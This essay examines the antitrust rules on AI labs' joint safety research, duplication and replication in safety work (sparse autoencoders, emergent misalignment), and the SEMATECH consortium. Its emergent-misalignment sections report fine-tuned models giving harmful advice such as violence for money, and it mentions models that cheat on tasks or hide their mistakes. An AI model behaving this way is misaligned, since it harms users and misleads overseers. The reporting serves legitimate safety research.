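Safety benefits are hard to include in this comparison. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. One of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Most joint research does little harm to competition, so it needs little justification. The problem is much worse for a coordinated slowdown, which Felstead treats as the harder legal case because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output.

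The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring antitrust cases. Private parties can too, and they normally recover three times their losses if they win. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Those statements may not be enough to win the case.

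### The research acts of 1984 and 1993

Supporters of the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology. Chip makers formed the consortium SEMATECH three years later. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

The amended law, the U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), defines a joint venture broadly. Two or more companies qualify if they act together for purposes such as doing theoretical analysis, running experiments, testing prototypes, or collecting and exchanging research information, even if they don't set up a new company or share a laboratory.

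A court may not treat a contract to carry out such a venture as illegal per se. It must apply the rule of reason, including under similar state laws, and consider effects on competition in both research and products. If someone brings a frivolous case and loses, the court can make them pay the companies' legal fees. The Justice Department explains that companies get these protections automatically.

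To limit damages, they also have to notify the government:

1. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, the companies tell the Justice Department and the FTC who is taking part and what the venture is for.
2. Within 30 days, the government publishes a notice in the Federal Register, its official journal. The notice names the companies and describes the research in general terms. The rest of the filing stays confidential.
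3. Once the notice appears, or after 30 days if the government misses its deadline, anyone who later sues over the notified conduct can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs.
4. If the membership changes, the companies have another 90 days to report it.

Suppose a court finds that a venture cost its members' customers $50 million. The members would normally owe $150 million. If they had notified the government by filing a short form, they would owe $50 million plus interest. Filing doesn't give the venture official approval, so the agencies can still sue to stop it, and a court can still find it illegal.

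The act does not protect companies that divide up a market or restrict what members sell. It also doesn't protect exchanges of information about costs, prices, profits, marketing or distribution unless the research reasonably requires them. Limits on members' outside research are protected only if they are needed to stop misuse of the venture's secrets or results. Conduct outside the act isn't automatically illegal, but the ordinary rules apply to it, including liability for triple damages.

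Felstead points out that the guarantee of the rule of reason covers only people who are making or performing a contract. Two safety researchers from rival labs who exchange information at a conference probably have no contract, so they can't rely on the guarantee, although a court might well apply the rule of reason anyway.

### The missing guidelines

From 2000, companies could also consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for projects that were very unlikely to harm competition. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would help frontier labs much. A project by two labs might have met the research test, but a project by all six members of the Frontier Model Forum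 (FMF) would have left few comparable rivals outside.

The FTC and DOJ withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, after a 3–2 vote at the FTC. They objected that the guidelines didn't account for technologies such as AI and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported that the agencies cautioned that the withdrawal didn't change how they would scrutinise collaborations. The law therefore stayed the same, but companies had less guidance on how the agencies would apply it.

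In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments by 24 April on a replacement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* noted in August that several respondents had asked for guidance on AI risks and that the agencies had issued none. Experts were still asking for guidance in November.

### The European exemption

The European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts certain categories in advance. Regulation 2023/1066 is the block exemption for research and development, and companies that meet its conditions don't have to notify anyone. Competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% and they all have access to the final results. They lose the exemption if they use the agreement to fix prices or to stop each other from doing unrelated research. The Commission, as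 quoted by Felstead, expects the most progress from joint research when companies contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities".

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could easily have a combined market share above 25%, depending on how officials define the market. That would not make a joint project illegal, but the companies would have to show that its benefits justified any restriction of competition. The American act has no limit on market share, so it suits the largest labs better. But it gives them less certainty, because even a venture that clearly qualifies has to pass the rule of reason.

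### Four examples

A joint grant fund, such as the AI Safety Fund, is the easiest case under American law because the companies can sign a contract and pay for experiments without discussing their products. They would have a legal problem if they also agreed how much each would spend on its own safety research. In the economists' model of two firms, rivals with small spillovers did less research when they set budgets together, and a court would look for this kind of harm to competition in research.

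A shared benchmark is also fairly safe. Felstead thinks labs that jointly design tests or exchange technical benchmarks would probably qualify as a joint venture. Each company can decide for itself how to use the scores. If the companies agreed not to sell any model that scored below 80%, they would be restricting sales and would lose the act's protection. They could instead let a standards body set the threshold, and the body could get protection if its procedures were open and balanced and allowed appeals. But the act doesn't extend this protection to the companies taking part, which matters for the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

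The legal treatment of exchanging unpublished safety results depends more on the details. Suppose one lab finds that a certain training method makes models hide their mistakes, and tells a rival before publishing. This is an exchange of research information, so it fits the act's definition if the labs have a contract. Just Security argues that formal contracts and notifications are too slow for urgent problems. A standing agreement might solve part of this, since companies could sign it once and use it repeatedly, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) do with their confidential channel. A harder problem is that test scores for an unreleased model also hint at the lab's next product.

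An exchange that reveals release dates is the most dangerous of the four. If a lab asks a competitor to check a safeguard "before we launch on 14 March", the competitor learns when to cut its prices or bring forward its own launch. Felstead lists projected release dates among the commercially sensitive facts that could weaken competition. Under the act, the companies would have to show that the research reasonably required the date, and it probably didn't, because the first lab could have asked for an answer within two weeks. The date alone wouldn't prove a conspiracy, but if both companies then moved their launches, a claimant could use the message as evidence that they had agreed to do so.

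### Whether the law deters useful work

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead accepts that most safety collaboration would probably survive a legal challenge, but argues that companies can't be sure of this beforehand. An investigation is expensive and takes up staff time even if the company wins, so a cautious lawyer may refuse permission for a legal project. Felstead suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to released ones. However, both companies would have had sufficient commercial reason not to show a competitor an unreleased model.

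Testimony by the FMF's director, Chris Meserole, quoted in Just Security, is better evidence. He told Congress that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation of their models, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. However, countering distillation could mean that rivals jointly refuse to serve a customer, which is legally riskier than comparing test results. Yet the same companies had been exchanging jailbreaks for a year under their 2025 agreement. Just Security also reports that employees at leading labs often blame company lawyers in private. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people who want the law changed, and nobody has counted the projects that lawyers stopped.

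The disagreement became public in September 2026. Dario Amodei asked the government to enable cooperation on the pace of AI development, through a standards body or antitrust waivers. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the companies didn't need a waiver to coordinate on safety, and cited the airline industry as a precedent. The two men were partly talking about different kinds of cooperation, and joint safety research is much easier to defend than an agreement about pace.

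Others suspected the companies' motives. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an exemption. He worried that new rules would keep challengers out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, though they too proposed a way to hold safety talks. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

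This suspicion has some precedent, since the engineers in the 1978 case also said they were protecting the public. But the critics were mostly objecting to a request for permission to slow down together. Their objection is much weaker against a grant fund or a published benchmark, which rivals outside the group can also use.

### The bill in Congress

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would create a narrower exemption. It would let companies exchange information and assistance on severe risks, such as weapons development, theft of models by hostile states and loss of human control. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing those risks. This exemption would not cover price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of information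 about prices or costs. A separate provision would cover coordinated delays if the companies told the Justice Department first.

The bill follows a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and the following year Congress added an exemption. Some experts think the 2014 statement already covers AI safety well enough. A Just Security article by people who helped develop the bill argues that a statement by federal agencies can't stop private lawsuits or state-law claims.

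The bill's condition about purpose could be a serious limitation for joint research, because only an "insubstantial" part of an action may have another purpose. Learning from human preferences made models both safer and easier to sell, and two labs developing such a method today might struggle to prove that sales were an insubstantial part of their reasons. They might be better off under the 1984 act, which has no such test of motive. The public would also learn less about coordinated delays than about ordinary research ventures, because the bill would require the government to keep notices of delays secret, whereas under the 1984 act it publishes the names of companies that notify it.

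The bill's progress is hard to follow. In mid-September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed source as saying that it was now part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year. By early December there was no sign that Congress had enacted it.

Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled about slowing or coordinating releases opposed an exemption, but thought guidance would help even with that. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it explains how it might respond to a specific plan. These letters often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered jailbreak but tolerable for a grant fund or a benchmark. Ferguson may also be open to guidance. In 2024 he voted against withdrawing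 the old guidelines, and he has since said the decision left "millions of businesses in the dark".

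## Duplicated work and independent replication

Most joint safety research is probably legal, so the case for it depends on what it achieves. Felstead expects it to stop labs from repeating each other's work and mistakes. But some repetition is useful, because a result that only one team has obtained may be wrong, and three teams are more likely than one to find a solution.

### Repeating work by accident and on purpose

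Duplication means repeating work, with little gain in knowledge, because the team doesn't know the earlier result or can't get access to it. Replication means repeating work to check a result. Researchers can do a direct replication, which uses the original method again, usually with new data, or they can test the same claim by another method. In a parallel search, several teams look for an answer that nobody has found yet.

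Suppose lab A finds that adding examples of honest failure to a model's training data makes the model cheat less on programming tasks, and lab B independently runs the same experiment. If neither publishes, both labs have paid for the same finding and neither has any more reason to trust it. If both publish, each experiment checks the other at no extra cost. Comparing them would probably expose a lucky result or a programming error, but not a mistake that both labs made, such as relying on the same automatic grader that misses subtler kinds of cheating.

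| | Both labs keep their results secret | Both labs publish |
|---|---|---|
| Same grader | Waste | A weak check, which can catch bad luck and slips but not a fault in the grader |
| Different graders | Mostly waste, since neither lab knows that the other agrees | A strong check |

Labs would learn most by designing their tests separately and sharing the results afterwards. If lab B reads lab A's plans at the start, it may drop its own experiment, which saves money but leaves lab A's result unchecked, or it may copy lab A's grader, along with any faults in it.

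### Three teams looking for one answer

Suppose that three teams are looking for a way to stop models from cheating, and that each has a 30% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or about 66%. The first team provides 30 percentage points of this, the second adds 21 and the third nearly 15. Each extra team is worth less than the one before, but none of them is wasted.

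Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all three have picked the same approach and will stand or fall together. In that case three teams are no better than one, so the overall probability falls to

0.5 × 0.657 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.479

or about 48%. If the teams were certain to share one approach, it would be 30%, and two of them could be working on something else.

Joint planning can raise or lower the figure. It moves closer to 66% when teams divide up the possible approaches, and closer to 30% when a popular research agenda leads them all to the same one. A team that succeeds also has to tell the others, or they will keep searching for something that already exists.

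### The value of a second positive result

A similar calculation applies to checking a finding. Suppose that 30% of the claims in some field are true. A test supports 80% of the true claims, which is its power, and wrongly supports 20% of the false ones. After one positive result, the probability that a claim is true is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The table shows what would happen on average to 1,000 such claims, of which 300 are true.

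| Results | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Two positives, independent tests | 192 | 28 | 87% |
| Two positives, tests with the same flaw | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| A positive, then a negative from an independent test | 48 | 112 | 30% |

An independent second test removes most of the 140 false claims, but a test that makes the same mistakes as the first removes none of them. If an independent test fails to confirm a finding, confidence in it falls back to its level before the first test.

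*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026), a study from building research, argues that a replication may be worth more than a new claim where false findings are common. This probably applies to AI safety too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that independent replications are uncommon in AI generally, and argues that several teams should try to break every important safety claim because false reassurance could be so harmful.

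AI systems may make such checks cheaper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an AI agent, Faraday, that replicated claims from a number of papers. It also failed in several cases where the researchers were confident that the original result was sound. A failed replication is only weak evidence against a result if the replicator often fails to reproduce sound results. If the second test in the example had a power of only 40%, a negative result would lower confidence from 63% to 56%, rather than to 30%.

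### Sparse autoencoders at three labs

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that turn a model's internal numbers into features that people can sometimes name. By 2024 Anthropic had trained one with 34 million features, of which 22 million were almost never active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 and got the inactive share down to 7%. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, report that they had to store about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of recorded model activity to train the more than 400 autoencoders in their main release.

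The labs were partly working on the same technical problem, which was how to make an autoencoder use only a few features for each fragment of text. Anthropic's 2023 design encouraged this by penalising feature activity, which also made the active features look weaker than they were. OpenAI's version keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Google DeepMind's alternative appeared in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's version beat Anthropic's older design and was about as good as Google DeepMind's.

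The labs searched in parallel and published their results, and little of their work was pure duplication. Each lab could compare its design with the others', and each needed autoencoders for its own models anyway. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published replications and negative results that did not merit a full paper, a practice inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates. But all three labs were relying on the features proving useful in practice, and because they had chosen versions of the same approach, they could all fail for the same reason.

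Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that bet in the March 2025 report that announced their team's change of priorities. They trained detectors to identify harmful requests from the internal activity of a Gemma 2 model, using 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. A further 3,850 examples came from other sources and included jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

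A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the model's internal numbers, scored 0.999 even on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

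Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in autoencoders. They wrote that their own result would not have been enough to make them change direction, but that other groups had reported similar ones. Some of these results were less independent than they look. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match autoencoders, but two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had co-written the Google DeepMind report. Apollo Research had separately found that linear probes were better at detecting deception, but Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting requests to misuse biology.

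*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that researchers had published surprisingly few negative results of this kind. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same paper's two lead authors, reports that promising results kept disappearing once they had found a strong simple method to compare with. Other researchers may well have had the same experience without publishing it, in which case the field repeated the same work several times.

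A common way of scoring features may also have the kind of shared flaw that further tests cannot catch. It measures how well a short explanation, written by a language model, predicts when a feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores are about as good for random models, which have learned nothing, as for trained ones. If so, agreement between labs that rely on these scores is poor evidence that their features are meaningful.

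OpenAI kept using autoencoders, and three months after Google DeepMind's report it published a study in which they had been useful.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model further on one narrow task could make its behaviour worse in general, which they called emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws, it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. Companies often train models further for their own purposes, so it was important to find out whether the result was real.

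Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also produced it with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini. To look for the cause, they used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training. One especially important feature normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

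Wang and colleagues wrote that autoencoders had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did. If OpenAI had abandoned autoencoders when Google DeepMind gave them lower priority, it might have found this feature later or not at all. That is a reason for labs not to agree too quickly on which methods to drop. It doesn't refute Google DeepMind's result, because the task was different and Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour they were trying to explain.

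The OpenAI study was partly a direct replication and partly a check by another method. Wang and colleagues took 44 questions from Betley's group but used a stricter grader, and they read samples of the worst-scoring answers themselves. They thanked Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, among others, for feedback. The two companies seem to have cooperated informally on this subject, mostly by publishing their findings.

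Most later studies of emergent misalignment still rely on the original scoring method, in which a language model grades answers to a small set of questions, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The results depend on the choice of questions, grader and cut-off. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) copied the grader's instructions word for word. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also used the method unchanged but, because of the method's limits, relied mainly on a measure calculated from the model's own probabilities. Using one method makes studies easier to compare, but each new positive result then adds less evidence than it seems to.

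*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) shows how much the choice of test questions can matter. Betley's group featured eight questions, selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 20% of the answers to them were misaligned. On 48 questions the group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Anyone who reused the eight featured questions would have replicated the effect but also overstated its size.

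Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete and used a different grader. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. The training data also matters. Insecure code had an inconsistent effect on Llama-3.1-70B in their tests, whereas *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial data raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from zero to 40.7%.

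Claims about how to reverse the damage are less certain. Wang and colleagues had restored GPT-4o's good behaviour with 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a smaller model recover even faster, after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-4o result may still hold, since it came from a different model and different data, but somebody should check it for the same problem.

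OpenAI's explanation of the cause has more support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on four open models and again found features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Around the time of OpenAI's original study, another group used a different technique, averaging the difference in internal activity between good and bad answers, and found a pattern that controlled misalignment in much the same way. OpenAI's explanation is probably incomplete, because its follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some other features become less active.

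Not all of this work was duplication. GPT-4o's misalignment now looks much more certain than it did after the first paper, and the idea that most models are equally vulnerable looks doubtful. Researchers could have learned this more cheaply from a few studies that deliberately changed one thing at a time. Domingues and colleagues tried to do this for open models by training eight of them on 13 datasets with the same procedure. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

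A single team can also reduce its dependence on one set of materials. The experiments in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) at first all used the same eight harmful examples. The researchers then drew ten new sets in each of two subjects. Harmful examples presented as a model's earlier answers still caused about 30 percentage points more misalignment than the same content presented as documents.

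### Separate discoveries in cryptography

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They didn't say in their joint statement whether they had found the same weaknesses.

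The public therefore cannot tell what kind of repetition this was. If both labs found the same weakness in the same way, the second discovery was close to a direct replication. If they found the same weakness by different methods, the second discovery was a stronger check. If they found different weaknesses, the labs were searching in parallel and found more than either would have alone.

The labs may not have needed a second discovery to confirm the first, because some attacks are easy to verify. In July Anthropic had published two other findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026): an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version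 of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check, and even a computer-verified proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

The labs could not easily have avoided the repetition. Each lab tests its own models before release to learn what they can do, and would have needed to run those tests even if the other lab had already told it the answer. A lab that knew about a weakness could have used it to test whether its own model would find it too.

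The separate discoveries were probably most useful as evidence of what others could find. If two companies found such weaknesses within months, a third with a similar model might too, and might not tell anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI also noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Both companies are moving their systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Their cooperation consisted of a joint announcement and shared advice, and the statement mentions no joint search.

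### Whether joint work has reduced duplication

Nobody has published a measurement of whether joint work has reduced duplication in AI safety. Felstead does not estimate how often labs now repeat each other's mistakes or how many of those repeats coordination would prevent. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its existing tests, so the exercise added new checks more than it saved work.

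Shared tools have saved work in some cases. Apollo Research avoided months of programming by adopting Inspect, and university groups that use Gemma Scope don't have to train their own autoencoders. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind each built separate tests of how easily a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, within months of their researchers signing the same paper in favour of such tests. The two sets measure somewhat different things, so the overlap was not simply waste, but it shows that companies can agree on a priority without dividing up the work.

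Published papers would be the easiest place to start measuring duplication. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembled data on AI safety papers from 35 labs and other authors. Researchers could search a collection like this for pairs of papers on the same question, then check whether the later one cites the earlier and whether it uses a different method. But the most wasteful cases are probably those in which one company unknowingly repeats another's failed experiment, and these never appear in any collection of papers.

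To find projects that needlessly duplicated earlier work, an outside body such as AISI would need a confidential register of safety projects that labs had finished or abandoned. Each entry would give the question, method, start and end dates, approximate cost and result. Reviewers could identify overlapping projects and ask the people who ran the later ones whether they would have gone ahead if they had known about the earlier ones. The answers would give a rough figure for the money wasted, though people may be reluctant to admit that their project was unnecessary.

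The register could also support a controlled experiment. The body running the register could show a random half of the entries to the other labs and withhold the rest for six months. Suppose each half overlapped with 100 projects that other labs were planning, and the labs dropped 12 of the projects that overlapped with visible entries and four of those that overlapped with withheld ones. Sharing would then have prevented about eight overlapping projects.

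Reviewers would still have to work out how many of the eight were useful checks. If the labs had mainly dropped replications, sharing would have saved money but made the remaining results less reliable. The labs would also have to disclose what they spend on safety research. Economists needed spending data to study SEMATECH's effect on its members, and no frontier lab has published figures detailed enough for a similar study.

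## What pooled research did for chip makers

Economists have tried to measure whether pooled research saves money for chip makers, but not for AI companies. In 1987, American semiconductor companies including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments founded a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". Its 14 members competed with one another, and together they were losing ground to Japan.

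American chip makers' weakness was manufacturing. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore recalled, in a panel discussion recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), that American factories got 80–90% of their wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, to the end of the production line. Japanese factories managed 98%. Even on finished wafers, only 60% of American chips worked in 1986, compared with 75% in Japan, according to *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress.

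Each member paid SEMATECH 1% of its chip sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department roughly matched the total, which gave the consortium about $200 million a year. More than half of its 400 technical staff were members' employees, who moved to Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months and then took what they had learned back to their companies. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and members could spend as much as they liked on their own research.

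### From recipes to machines

SEMATECH's founders planned to work together on better ways of making chips. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that they planned to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house, mainly on their own factory. In 1988 and 1989, SEMATECH spent $177 million on that factory and its other buildings.

The members soon found they wanted different things. Moore recalled that some expected to receive the next generation of chip technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. The plan then changed, and *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) gives a more basic reason: companies didn't want to share the manufacturing processes they competed on. Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, such as coating, baking and etching. A company with a better process gets more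 working chips from the same wafer and can undercut its rivals.

In 1989, an internal SEMATECH study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, a share small enough to threaten the suppliers' survival. SEMATECH began paying those suppliers to improve their machines. By 1991, research outside the consortium took about 48% of its budget, and in 1992 the consortium's own expensive factory was running at about 60% of capacity.

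Members could share knowledge about machines more easily than recipes because they bought similar machines from the same suppliers. A company gained little by being the only one to know that an etching machine was unreliable, and all of them gained if somebody fixed it. Members also agreed on methods for testing equipment and calculating what it would cost to own, but they still competed on how well they used it.

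The precompetitive boundary therefore ran between what members bought and what they did with it, even though work on a machine that is about to go on sale is highly applied research. Companies may also misjudge where the boundary lies. GAO found that once members started talking, many discovered they had been guarding similar trade secrets.

Under the new agenda, suppliers worried that their designs would leak to competitors, so most projects moved to the suppliers' own sites, and the suppliers generally kept the intellectual property. LSI Logic and Harris, which had preferred the original programme, left in 1992 and 1993, and so did Micron. SEMATECH at first barred suppliers from selling jointly developed machines to non-members for a year. It dropped the rule in 1991 after protests, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

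By 1991 the share of working chips had risen to 84% in the United States and 93% in Japan, and American companies were losing market share more slowly. It is unclear how much SEMATECH contributed to this. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, which suited Intel. When GAO asked about their returns, six members said they were at least breaking even, while Harris and LSI Logic said they had received less than they expected.

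### What membership did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether membership in SEMATECH changed how much a company spent on research. They reasoned that members' total research spending, including dues, should rise if SEMATECH existed to make them pay for research that benefits the whole industry, and fall if it existed to stop them from repeating each other's work.

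The study used accounts for 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 founding members. Simple averages already suggested a fall among members relative to other companies.

| Research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 |

But new companies kept entering the industry, and they may have done more research than the ones they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore controlled for lasting differences between companies, conditions in each year, a company's age, and its spending the year before. With these controls, membership was associated with a drop of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. A drop of 1.4 points on members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion comes to about $300 million a year, or 9% of all research spending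 in the sample.

They interpret the lower spending as a sign of less duplication. A company that gets a test result from the consortium in Austin doesn't need to run the test itself, so it can learn as much as before while spending less. Members' profits also rose relative to other companies', as would be expected if members were duplicating less work.

Their reasoning can be put into a formula. Suppose that 14 equal members each pay in 1% of sales and the government doubles the total, so that SEMATECH spends 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar it spends replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member's total spending falls by

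28θ − 1

percent of sales. A fall of 1.4 means that θ is about 0.09. A dollar of joint research replaced only nine cents of any one member's work, but it did so 14 times over. Without the government's half, the formula becomes 14θ − 1 and the fall shrinks to 0.2. The real sums differ, since the largest members paid less than 1%, but on this reading public money accounts for more than half of the saving.

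### Other explanations for the drop

Lower spending could also mean that members were learning less because each was waiting for the others to do the research, as in the model of two firms. Fixed dues stopped SEMATECH's members from free-riding on the joint programme, but a member could still cut its own research and hope to learn from the others' staff in Austin. Productivity data might have shown whether this happened, since productivity should suffer if useful research stops, but Irwin and Klenow's figures were too erratic to settle the question.

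Sharing research can also increase total spending, because it can make new projects worthwhile, as Flamm and Wang (2003) point out in *SEMATECH Revisited*. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research and $30 million of product development to bring in $70 million of revenue. Neither would start alone. If they split the preliminary research, each pays $60 million in total and makes a $10 million profit, and their combined spending rises from nothing to $120 million.

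The companies that joined also differed from those that didn't. All six members in the sample were large manufacturers with a broad range of chips. The other 65 companies included ten that designed chips but didn't make them, and 12 that weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Allowing for lasting differences between companies doesn't remove this problem if large manufacturers' sales happened to recover faster than their research budgets in the same years. Irwin and Klenow did get similar results when they left out Intel or compared research with assets instead of sales.

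Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. They found that the sales and assets figures were swapped in the published table, and that one estimate, a drop of 1.04 points, should have been 0.01. In the corrected figures for the full period, research spending fell by 1.5 percentage points as a share of sales when larger companies were given more weight, and hardly at all when every company counted equally. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data widened the margins of error.

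Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH probably lowered its members' research spending somewhat, but that the drop doesn't show why they spent less. They gave more weight to the fact that members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is good evidence that the companies that stayed found the consortium useful, though it doesn't show whether anyone else benefited.

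### Which Japanese consortia worked

SEMATECH is a single case, but Japan's government sponsored well over a hundred research consortia between 1980 and 1992, enough to compare different designs. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that frequently took part spent more on research and got more out of it, so joint research doesn't always go with lower spending.

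In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara examined about 145 of these consortia. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to patent categories. The researchers then counted members' patents in those categories before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar companies outside the consortia. In one of their stricter comparisons, members gained about 5% in patents.

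The gain depended on who was in the group. Branstetter and Sakakibara compared members' patents to measure how similar their technology was, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used this as a proxy for spillovers because companies learn most easily from others that work on similar problems. They measured competition by how often two members sold the same kind of product, using data on 591 markets. In one set of estimates, raising technological similarity from the average of 0.47 to 0.68 was associated with about 14% more patents, and doubling product overlap from 0.17 to 0.34 was associated with about 8% fewer. In the most demanding test, the effect of technological similarity held up, but the effect of product overlap could have been due to chance.

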